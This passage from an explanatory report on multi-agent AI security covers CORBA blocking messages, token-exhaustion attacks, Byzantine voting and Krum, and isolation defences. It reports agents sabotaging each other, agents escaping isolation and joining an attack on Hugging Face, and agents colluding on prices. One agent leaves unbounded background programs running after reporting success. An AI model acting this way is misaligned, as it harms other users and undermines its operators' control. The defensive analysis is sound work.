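An attacker can also cause this kind of waste deliberately. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a message that makes a language-model agent repeat a useless response indefinitely and forward the message to neighbouring agents. The paper counts an agent as blocked once it keeps returning this response. The message contains nothing obviously dangerous, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may not refuse it.

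The researchers built groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They ran ten trials of each combination, starting from a randomly chosen agent. For comparison, they used a simpler injected instruction that told an agent to repeat its last action 100 times and ask the others to do so too. The results for ten agents were:

| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
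|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

Each figure is the average share of agents that the attack blocked. CORBA blocked a much larger share than the simpler attack with two of the models, but a slightly smaller one with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of three, the simpler attack often did as well or better. A message that keeps itself going helps mainly when it has to pass through more agents.

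CORBA blocked more agents when the group was arranged in a star, where all messages pass through one central agent, than when agents were connected at random. It blocked 92% to 98% of agents in stars, depending on the model, and 67% to 75% in random groups. An agent at the centre of a star can spread a blocking message to everyone, just as a malicious central agent could spread false beliefs among learning agents.

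Zhou and colleagues measured how many agents stopped working and how quickly, but not how much computing was wasted. They tested models that were current in early 2025, and newer models may resist better. The short warning that stopped self-spreading actions in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study should help here too, because this message contains an explicit instruction to pass it on, but nobody appears to have tested the warning against it.

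The cost of this kind of attack can grow faster than the number of repeated messages. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to inflate an agent's use of tokens, the pieces of text that providers count to bill for a model's work: persistent growth of the agent's context, very large tool outputs, and loops triggered by errors. The first two are expensive because an agent usually rereads its context at every step. If a hostile tool returns 10,000 tokens of useless text that stay in the context for 50 more steps, the agent reads half a million extra tokens. The paper's defence therefore limits the running total of input and output tokens across all model calls.

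In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried resource exhaustion on agents with real email accounts and permanent storage. A person who did not own the agents told two of them to reply to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is only about 6,700 tokens a day, but nothing in the instructions would have ended the exchange. The agents also began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked them to do.

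Other attempts took up storage and processing. One agent was asked to keep checking a file that would change with each check. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly named wasted resources as a problem but left both programs running. In another test, a researcher sent two agents emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, which an AI system could have done just as easily, and the mail server stopped working after about ten emails.

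### A jammer that learns when to transmit

Radio spectrum is also a shared resource, and researchers studied learning attackers there before language-model agents existed. *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) set a learning jammer against a learning transmitter. It is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows how one learner can exploit patterns in another's behavior.

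The transmitter chooses one of 16 channels in each time slot. In the main example, two channels are good at a time, and the good pair usually changes between slots in a fixed rotation. The transmitter sees only the channel it picks, and earns +1 for a good one and −1 for a bad one. After training without a jammer present, it picked a good channel about 95% of the time. When it tried a random channel in a tenth of slots to detect changes, it still picked a good one more than 85% of the time.

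The jammer can disturb one channel per slot. It knows neither the rotation nor the transmitter's policy, and it must choose before seeing what the transmitter does. Its reward is:

| | Transmitter on a good channel | Transmitter on a bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer picks the same channel | +1 | +0.5 |
| Jammer picks another channel | −1 | −0.5 |

Jamming a bad channel does no damage, because the transmission would fail anyway. The jammer still earns half a point because it correctly predicted the transmitter's choice, and a good prediction will be useful later.

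The jammer first trains by listening without jamming, so the transmitter has no reason to change its habits. It then attacks for a limited time, stops, and retrains if the transmitter has started to adapt. The researchers chose the cycle length to keep the transmitter from learning a completely new policy. Adversarial policies are easy to train against a frozen victim, and listening first gives the jammer something close to one, even though the transmitter can still learn.

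By simple arithmetic, a jammer that picked channels at random would hit the transmitter in one slot out of 16, cutting its success rate from 95% to about 89%. A jammer that always predicted the transmitter's choice would cut the rate to zero. But if the transmitter knew both good channels and chose between them by coin flip, even a jammer that knew the rotation could stop only half of its transmissions. Wang, Zhong and colleagues tested three defences meant to keep the jammer from learning the transmitter's behaviour, and reported significant improvements in the transmitter's accuracy.

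The jammer also needs to know whether it hit the right channel and whether the transmission succeeded. The researchers assume it can learn this from signal levels or the receiver's acknowledgements. Hiding the acknowledgements might therefore weaken the attack as much as changing the transmitter's habits would.

In more recent work, both the jammer and the transmitter have more options. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, study a jammer that listens for transmissions and changes its channels and detection thresholds over time. The transmitter can change its power and signal format as well as its channel. Lowering its power may keep it below the jammer's threshold, but also makes the signal harder to receive. In their experiments, the learning transmitter maintained high data rates as channels and jamming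 policies changed. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to several transmitters, which learn through QMIX, the method for cooperating teams, to avoid one another as well as the jammer.

### Noticing a conflict and getting out of it

The most general warning sign is a rise in activity without a rise in finished work. An operator can track requests per accepted job, or tokens per completed task, and compare them with the figures from a quiet week. In Anthropic's queue, a count of requests alone would have shown that the agents were very active, but not whether they were finishing work.

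On a shared machine, more specific signs include a service that keeps switching back to an earlier version, processes that stop without an error of their own, and an account that loses access although no administrator changed it. Background programs that nobody requested are another sign, especially if their names don't match what they do. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, advises operators to review logs regularly and watch for automated changes to scripts. Logs are more useful if they also record the instruction behind each action. On a radio link, failures that follow the transmitter to whichever channels it prefers suggest a jammer that is learning, because ordinary interference wouldn't normally follow it.

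These signs can be misleading. At the start of Shapira and colleagues' test of endless conversations, an owner mistook two agents' replies to each other for an infinite loop and shut one agent down. A user had been prompting them every few messages.

An agent that discovers a rival can stop, negotiate or ask a human. Stopping prevents further damage and is the right first step when continuing would destroy someone else's work. But if an agent always stops, any rival that persists gets the resource, and an attacker can exploit the rule. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher used an agent's real mistake to pressure it into agreeing to leave its server. The agent then refused to respond to other users until its owner told it to stay.

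Negotiation works well for resources that agents can divide, such as slots in a queue, but less well when only one side can get what it wants. The two agents that lost the contest to Rust gave up something that belonged to their users, who had not agreed to any contest. Negotiation also depends on honest statements. A hostile rival can falsely claim an urgent deadline, just as the small negotiating model falsely claimed that scissors beat rock.

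When two owners' instructions contradict each other, the agent should ask a human, because only the owners can decide which instruction takes priority. Waiting for an answer takes time, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment did much of their damage while trying to protect their own progress. An owner can reduce the pressure to act this way by telling each agent in advance to pause its changes when it finds another agent at work, save its progress, and leave a note saying what it was asked to do and by whom. The owner also has to name someone who will answer, because an agent that never gets a reply stays blocked, as it would if another agent had locked it out.

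## Limiting what a hostile agent can reach

Isolation can limit the harm a hostile agent does even if the agent ignores instructions, such as an instruction to pause when it meets a rival. The owner allows agents to affect one another only through channels the owner has chosen, and limits what may pass through each. Closing a channel gives agents one less way to harm each other, but usually also makes it harder for them to work together.

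Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort research on language-model agents by the boundary at which isolation first fails. Their survey uses five boundaries, shown here with invented warehouse examples:

| Boundary | What should stay separate | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's request and the owner's standing instructions | A customer's delivery note changes the agent's rules |
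| Agent and tool | A tool's output and the agent's decisions | A route planner's reply contains an order, and the agent follows it |
| Agent and execution | A plan and the resulting action | A robot runs a new program before anyone has checked it |
| Agent and agent | A colleague's contribution and a command | A robot drops its delivery because another robot told it to |
| System and environment | Observed content and instructions | An agent obeys text printed on a parcel |

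Crossing a boundary isn't a failure in itself. Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract:

$$\Gamma_i = (T_i, A_i, C_i, S_i)$$

The contract sets how far the receiver should trust an input (T), what authority the input carries (A), what capabilities it can use (C) and what stored information it may change (S). Isolation fails when an input exceeds any of these limits. Suppose the contract lets a robot's unconfirmed report that aisle four is closed change the receiver's route for ten minutes. If the receiver deletes aisle four from its permanent map, the report has exceeded its limit on stored information, even if the aisle really is closed.

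The survey also found that research on isolation between agents is less systematic than research on hostile users and web content. Much of the advice below therefore rests on demonstrations and general security practice, with few measurements of how much damage each defense prevents.

### Machines, accounts and permissions

Separate machines and accounts mainly prevent direct tampering, such as stopping another agent's programs or editing its files. They don't protect anything the agents still share. For example, the Claude agents that sabotaged one another's work had separate virtual machines but shared the backend they fought over.

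The owner also has to decide what each account may do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. A delivery robot, for example, needs to read the floor map but not edit it. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a guide from the computer security company Trail of Bits, advises designers to treat every agent as possibly compromised and work out what it could do if it were.

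That calculation has to include what the agent can get other agents to do, as in the hijacking attacks by Triedman and colleagues. If a warehouse scheduler carries out any request from a robot, a hostile robot effectively has the scheduler's permissions too. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that agents with more permissions check the output of agents with fewer permissions before acting on it.

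The company also recommends putting security checks in the software that routes work between agents, because an attacker can deceive an agent that does the checking. The checks need to cover every source of input. In one of the company's demonstrations, a check on web content misses a malicious instruction because the instruction is in the web address.

Tight permissions make it harder for agents to help one another. An agent that can't edit another agent's program has to report a bug in it and wait for a fix. Somebody also has to update the permissions whenever the work changes. Permissions that expire at the end of a task reduce the risk that an agent keeps access it no longer needs, but they add to this upkeep.

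### Quotas

A quota limits how much of a shared resource each agent can use, which protects the others from exhaustion attacks. Suppose a service completes 100 jobs a minute. Nine honest agents send 10 requests each, and one hostile agent sends 10,000. If the service picks jobs at random, the honest agents together get

$$100 \times \frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9 \text{ jobs a minute}$$

With a cap of 10 requests per agent, only 100 requests enter the draw. The service can complete all of them, so the honest agents get all 90 of their jobs done.

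The cap works only if the hostile agent can't pretend to be several agents. If the service counts requests by account and lets anyone open new ones, the result changes quickly:

| Rule | Requests in the draw | Honest agents' jobs | Hostile agent's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,090 | 0.9 | 99.1 |
| 10 per account, one hostile account | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 per account, 10 hostile accounts | 190 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
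| 10 per account, 100 hostile accounts | 1,090 | 8.3 | 91.7 |

An owner should therefore tie quotas to something an agent can't create for itself, such as a physical robot or a paying customer.

Rejecting requests also uses capacity. If each rejection takes half a percent of the work of a job, rejecting 9,990 requests uses the capacity for about 50 jobs. A separate gateway in front of the service can reject them without slowing it down. The quota should count work as well as requests, since 10 enormous jobs could do as much damage as 10,000 small ones.

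A fixed cap wastes capacity when demand is uneven. An honest agent with 30 urgent jobs gets only 10 done in the first minute, even if the other agents are idle. The owner can instead guarantee each agent 10 jobs a minute and lend out whatever the others don't use. A hostile agent may take all the spare capacity, but it can't take the other agents' guaranteed shares. This works well for short jobs, but capacity lent to an hour-long job is hard to take back.

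Quotas also help when nobody is hostile, as with the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue.

### Restricting who can write to whom

Restricting which agents can message each other makes it harder for false statements and self-spreading instructions to spread. Ten agents that can all write to each other have 90 one-way routes. If each agent can write only to the next one in a chain, there are nine routes, and a hostile agent in seventh place can reach only the three after it. Having so few routes also lets an owner who detects a hostile agent quarantine it without cutting off everyone else.

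A chain of agents should not loop back to its start. Trail of Bits demonstrates a loop in which one agent runs code that creates a webpage, and another agent reads the page and sends new work to the first. A malicious instruction can therefore return after the original task has finished. The company advises designers to avoid such loops or control them deliberately.

However, the arrangement that best contains an infection may be bad at correcting mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, plausible errors hurt linear groups the most. Adding a supervisor may help, but a hostile supervisor can reach every agent. An owner has to decide which of these risks is greater before removing routes between agents.

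How much useful cooperation these limits prevent depends on the task. Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in open-source software. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the independent agents and the group found about the same number per token.

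Cutting communication therefore seems to do little harm when the work divides into separate pieces. But the two methods also differed in who decided where to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forum. The methods found only 12 flaws in common, which suggests that an owner could use both.

### Separate memories

Giving each agent its own memory limits poisoning, because a false entry affects only the agent that stored it and any agents to which that agent passes it on. In a shared memory, every agent can read the false entry, which stays there after the hostile agent has gone.

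*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an accident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A hostile agent could waste a team's time in the same way by creating a single file with a convincing name.

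Jing and colleagues argue that shared memory and connections between agents make recovery much harder than in a single-agent system. Agents forward, summarise and store one another's results, so a false entry can survive in other forms after the owner deletes the original. Poisoned memory can also stay unused until a later task triggers it.

Damage from a hostile agent is easier to undo when each agent has its own memory. Suppose six agents each write 20 entries an hour to a shared memory, and the owner discovers a false entry five hours after it was written. Any of the 600 entries written since then may depend on it. Restoring the copy from five hours ago removes the damage but also deletes every honest entry written since. With separate memories, the owner can start with the hostile agent's 100 entries and trace only the messages it sent.

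If agents have to share a memory, the owner can label each entry with its author and evidence, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends for shared files. Such labels would have shown that an agent had created the contact list's file without a source. Jing and colleagues want researchers to test whether the labels survive summarising, which is when an owner most needs them. Trail of Bits suggests restricting memory to predefined values where possible. For example, an agent that reports the weather might store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as a user's preference. This prevents malicious instructions from being stored, but it also prevents the agent from remembering anything its designer didn't expect.

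Dividing information among agents can also make their decisions worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that favoured the better one were each known to only one agent. An agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The groups could discuss the choice before voting, but those running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and those running on the other models in only 17% to 36%. Anthropic arranged the facts to mislead the groups, so dividing information probably does less harm in ordinary work.

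### Treating messages as data

An agent that has to receive messages can still treat them as information rather than orders. This blocks attacks that depend on the agent following instructions, including instructions to pass the attack on to other agents.

The most practical way to limit what a hostile agent can reach is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing freely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a travel assistant that forwards a request without saying where the traveller will start. The booking agent assumes the trip starts at the head office and books a flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would find the departure field empty and stop to ask.

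For the warehouse, a form might contain an aisle number and the word "open" or "closed". With 20 aisles, only 40 messages are possible, so a tester can try all of them on the victim, which nobody could do with free text. A hostile robot can still lie about whether an aisle is open, but it can't use the form to tell the other robots to abandon their deliveries.

The receiving software also has to track where a request came from. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of the source to each input and adding to that record as the input passes between agents. The system can then refuse to run code if the request began on an unknown webpage, even if a trusted agent passed it on. CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that did best in AutoDojo's tests, work in a similar way.

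A form can't carry information that its designer didn't plan for. If a robot finds oil on the floor and the form has no field for it, the other robots will drive into the oil. A free-text notes field solves this problem but lets agents send each other instructions again, unless the notes go only to a person or to an agent with very few permissions.

### What the victim still has to see

None of these measures stops a hostile agent from attacking through its ordinary behaviour. A self-driving car has to watch the car in front of it, even if that car brakes in a way designed to confuse it. KataGo can't choose a sensible move without seeing its opponent's stones, and masking the humanoid runner's view of its opponent made it lose more often to an ordinary blocker.

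The owner can sometimes arrange the work so that agents don't have to interact. Two robots assigned separate aisles don't have to react to each other, although each may have to take longer routes. This doesn't work in a market or on a public road, where interacting with other agents is part of the task.

Agents can also communicate through behaviour that other agents observe. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. With a private channel, they began agreeing on prices almost immediately. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still used the public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. Hiding the list might have stopped this, but buyers and sellers need to see prices for the market to work.

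Isolation also helps little when the work itself is harmful. If a team needs a stock-counting program from one of its members, the owner has to let the program through, and it may count the stock wrongly even if its format and permissions are correct.

### Testing isolation before relying on it

Agents may find channels that their owner didn't know about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test in July 2026. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

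OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already tested and validated the isolated environment. The agents still communicated, through a shared service for installing software. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, that service isn't explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating. A test that checked only whether an agent could break out of its own machine might have missed this, so tests also need to cover the ways agents could reach one another.

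A better test starts by listing every place where one agent can leave something that another can read, including file names, caches and public websites. Anderson describes a separate case in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs through public code repositories. After making the list, the tester can give one agent a random six-digit number and ask a second agent, which should have no contact with the first, to report it. A guess would be right once in a million attempts, so a correct answer is strong evidence of a channel. If the answer is wrong, there may still be a channel that these two agents didn't find.

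The test agents should be as capable as the ones the owner plans to use, and should have enough time and a reason to look for a way out of their isolation. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents given easy tasks might never have looked for help, and the isolation would have appeared to work.

Owners also need to repeat the test after repairs and other changes. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, it cleared the first message board without recognising what the board was for, and agents later created another. The company now plans to have its own models continuously test the isolation with simulated attacks.

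Its technical report also recommends using several independent controls rather than assuming that any single one is fully robust. If an attacker gets past each of two controls once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, it gets past both once in 10,000. Two controls that rely on the same password or server can fail together, and the attacker may then get past both almost once in 100 attempts. The tester should therefore switch off or break each control in turn and check whether the others still keep the agents apart.

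## Using redundancy to outvote hostile agents

Isolation leaves open the channels agents need for their work, so a hostile agent can still lie through them. If the owner can ask several agents the same question, the honest ones may outvote the liar. How many honest agents this takes depends mainly on who counts the votes and how often honest agents make the same mistake.

### Voting with a trusted counter

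Suppose n agents report whether aisle four is open, and a short program that no agent can change counts the votes. Up to f of the agents are traitors, meaning hostile members of the group. They do the most damage by all giving the same wrong answer, which then gets f votes. If all n − f honest agents give the right answer, it wins when

$$n - f > f, \quad \text{that is, when } n \ge 2f + 1$$

Three agents can therefore withstand one traitor, and seven can withstand three.

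This rule assumes that honest agents are never wrong. Suppose instead that seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each honest one is independently right 80% of the time. Traitors always vote for the wrong answer, so the right answer needs four votes from the 7 − f honest agents:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=4}^{7-f}\binom{7-f}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{\,7-f-k}$$

The majority of the seven agents is right 96.7% of the time with no traitors, 90.1% with one, 73.7% with two and 41.0% with three. With two traitors, the vote is less accurate than a single honest agent, but the owner doesn't know which agents are honest. Asking one of the seven at random would give the right answer only 57% of the time, so the vote is still worth holding. With three traitors, a random pick is right 46% of the time, slightly more often than the vote.

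More agents help if the share of traitors is small enough. In a large group, the honest agents cast about 0.8(n − f) right votes, which is more than half of all votes when

$$\frac{f}{n} < 1 - \frac{1}{2 \times 0.8} = 37.5\%$$

If honest agents are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 17%. With no hostile agents, a committee whose members are each right more than 50% of the time approaches 100% accuracy as it grows, provided that their errors are independent. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to committees of models.

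### Agreement without a trusted counter

A group may have no vote counter that every member trusts, for example when robots lose contact with the control room. A traitor can then tell different colleagues different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Without signed messages, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, including the commander, to withstand f traitors.

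The argument starts with three members. Robot A tells B and C either "go" or "wait", and B and C then tell each other what they heard. Consider two cases:

- A is honest and says "go" to both. C is hostile and tells B that A said "wait". B has to go, because an honest A told it to.
- A is hostile. It says "go" to B and "wait" to C. C is honest and tells B that A said "wait".

B receives the same messages in both cases, "go" from A and "wait" from C. Since B has to go when A is honest, it also goes when A is hostile. C is in the same position with the orders reversed. It has heard "wait" from A and "go" from B, and as far as it can tell, A may be honest and B lying. C therefore waits while B goes, so the two honest robots disagree. Further messages don't help if the traitor keeps its story consistent. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal arguments like this one, and refer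 to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.)

The same limit applies to larger groups. If some method let 3f members withstand f traitors, three robots could use it to withstand one hostile robot among them. Each robot would simulate a third of the members, so the hostile one would control at most f of them. Three robots can't withstand a hostile one, so no such method exists.

Adding a fourth robot, D, is enough to withstand one hostile robot. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them forwards the order it received to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three orders it then has. If A is honest and orders "go" but D is hostile, B receives "go" from both A and C, which outvotes anything D sends. If A is hostile, the other three are honest and forward A's orders accurately, so they all have the same three orders and find the same majority.

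This takes nine messages for one order. Withstanding more traitors requires more rounds of relaying, and the count rises to 156 messages with two traitors among seven members and 3,609 with three among ten. The method also assumes that every message arrives, that its receiver knows who sent it, and that members can tell when a message is missing.

Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 members. In the three-robot case, B and C can show each other the two contradictory orders that A signed, which proves A is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures, loyal members can agree no matter how many traitors there are. But a traitor can still sign the same false report for everyone. Agreement guarantees only that loyal members use the same information, so an owner with signed messages still needs 2f + 1 separate observations of aisle four to outvote f false ones.

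### Language models as voters

These guarantees assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups with 15 honest agents, running on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, sometimes failed to agree even when there were few enough traitors for agreement to be possible in theory. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that groups with hostile members failed mostly by never reaching a decision, and less often by settling on a bad one. A traitor meant only to stop a team from working may therefore not need to win any votes.

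Stronger models also don't always make good use of redundant reports. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that this was possible. At higher rates, agents running on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy fell to 62% for agents running on Sonnet models. An owner would probably do better to have ordinary software compare the reports and count the votes, and to use language models only to supply the reports.

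The limit of a third matters when agents depend on one another for information, as when only one robot has seen aisle four. An agent that can solve the problem itself doesn't need to trust the others and can reject their wrong answers, even when most of them are malicious. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents withstood up to six malicious members out of seven, but they were solving school mathematics problems, which an agent can work out alone.

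### Averaging reports that may be false

When agents report numbers, the owner needs robust aggregation, a way to combine the numbers so that a few false reports can't change the result much. Suppose five robots report how many minutes it takes to cross an aisle: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The mean is 20.8. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, is 1.03.

The hostile robot can set the mean to any value. The four honest reports add up to 4, so if it reports 31, the mean is 7. Giving the robots unequal weights doesn't solve this, because the hostile robot can offset a small weight with a larger report. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a weighted sum of reports withstands even one Byzantine member. The trimmed mean, by contrast, stays between 0.97 and 1.03 whatever the hostile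 robot reports.

Trimming works only if the owner drops enough reports. If a sixth robot also reports 100 and the owner still drops only one report from each end, the trimmed mean rises to 25.8. The owner must therefore know roughly how many members could be hostile, as *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out. The median works without this estimate as long as fewer than half the members are hostile, and here it is 1.05. Trimming would also have stopped the stubborn agent that pulled an averaging network towards its own value, because its honest neighbours would have dropped its report in every round.

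### Choosing one report with Krum

In distributed training, each report is a gradient, a list of perhaps millions of numbers that says how to adjust a model. Trimming treats every number in the list separately. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, instead selects one complete list that lies close to many others. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives each list g_i the score

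$$s_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where C_i contains the n − f − 2 lists closest to g_i. Krum uses the list with the lowest score, and requires n ≥ 2f + 3. With the five travel times and f = 1, each report is compared with its two closest neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, 0.01 for both reports of 1.0, and nearly 20,000 for 100, so Krum picks 1.0.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule to withstand any number of traitors below half, the most that any such rule can. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring lists. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

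But a traitor doesn't have to send an outlier. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that shifts every number slightly away from the honest average, by less than honest lists normally vary. Suppose each of d numbers varies independently among honest workers with standard deviation σ, and the traitor shifts every number by zσ from the average. The typical squared distances are then

$$\text{honest to honest: } 2d\sigma^2, \qquad \text{traitor to honest: } (1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$$

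With z = 0.5, the traitor's list is closer to the honest lists than they are to one another, so Krum tends to select it. Each honest list differs from the average by many small amounts that add up over millions of numbers. The traitor's list also differs a little in each number, but always in the direction that does harm, so its errors don't cancel out over many rounds of training as honest errors mostly do.

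The attack needs a few corrupted workers to estimate the average and the spread, but it works against Krum even if only one of them sends the malicious list. It also worked against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines trimming with Krum.

This doesn't contradict Krum's original proof, which requires honest gradients to vary little compared with their average. With five workers, one of them malicious, the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average must be less than 1/18 of the average's squared length. Gradients usually shrink as training nears its end, so this condition may stop holding then. An owner can reduce the spread by having each worker compute each gradient from more data, which leaves the attacker less room to hide a shift.

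### Q-learning over unreliable links

Filtering out extreme reports can also harm honest learners. In Q-learning, an agent estimates a Q-value for each action in each situation, here the total cost it expects if it takes that action. In the distributed version, each agent sees only its own costs and learns the team's average by exchanging Q-values with its neighbours. If agent A drops B's value as extreme while B keeps A's, information flows only from A to B, which biases the average. Methods that filter this way therefore generally guarantee only nearly optimal values.

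*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) describes a method that avoids this bias. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, which relay it to their own neighbours. An agent uses a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies, where F is the number of links that an attacker can corrupt in each round of messages.

A value that arrives 3F + 1 times must be genuine, because an attacker who corrupts F links in each round can produce at most 3F false copies. Each corrupted link can deliver a false value to the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may receive one in the first round and relay it in good faith. The attacker can insert F more false copies in the second round.

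For enough genuine copies to arrive, the network must be what Lee and Panagou call (6F + 1, 0)-redundant. Any two agents must have either at least 6F + 1 separate routes of one or two links between them, or no such route. The well-connected pairs must also connect the whole group. Of the 6F + 1 routes, the attacker can spoil 2F in the first round and F in the second, which leaves the required 3F + 1. If the network meets this condition throughout, all agents learn the optimal values with probability 1, given enough time and standard assumptions such as trying every action in every situation infinitely often.

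In a simulation, ten robots learned which pair to assign to each of six tasks while an attacker corrupted one link per round. The new method found the best pair for every task, but an earlier method that filters out extreme values got four wrong.

The method needs a densely connected network. The simulated network had seven robots connected to every other robot, which gave it 42 of the 45 possible links. The same design needs at least 14 robots to withstand two corrupted links. More importantly, the proof assumes that every agent is honest and only the links are under attack. Lee and Panagou assume this because a group that includes Byzantine agents generally can't learn the exact optimum. Their method could protect a fleet from interference with its radio messages, but not from a robot that reports false costs. Signed messages would expose altered values with far fewer links, but they wouldn't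 stop an attacker from blocking messages.

### Seven copies of one model

Redundancy helps much less if honest agents make the same mistakes. Many owners would build a voting group from copies of one language model, and copies often make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a computer game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperating partner, all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

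These examples show agents making similar choices, but choosing the same branch name isn't an error. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories. However, direct measurements have also found shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the six, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters always fail on the same questions.

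*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows what correlation does to a vote. If N voters are each right with probability p and their correctness has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

As N grows, the variance falls towards a lower limit of p(1 − p)ρ. With ρ = 0.80, seven voters reduce the variance only as much as 1.2 independent voters would, and adding more voters can't raise that number above 1.25. With ρ = 0.42, seven voters are equivalent to 2.0 independent voters, and the limit is 2.4.

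The seven-agent example can include this with a simple model of correlation. With probability ρ, all honest agents give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise they answer independently as before. The majority is then right in:

| Traitors among seven | Independent errors | ρ = 0.42 | ρ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 85.9% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 76.4% | 78.7% |
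| 3 | 41.0% | 57.4% | 72.2% |

When there are no traitors and agents err independently, a vote is right 16.7 percentage points more often than a single agent. This gain shrinks to 9.7 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.42, and to 3.3 points when it is 0.80. With two or three traitors, however, groups with correlated errors do better than independent ones. Honest agents that answer alike rarely split their votes, so a minority of traitors can't easily outvote them.

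Seven copies of an agent can outvote three traitors only if the number of traitors doesn't grow. An attacker who finds a message that turns one copy against its owner can send it to all seven, and the group then has seven traitors. For a group of copies, this is probably a greater danger than the honest mistakes they share.

### Mixing model families

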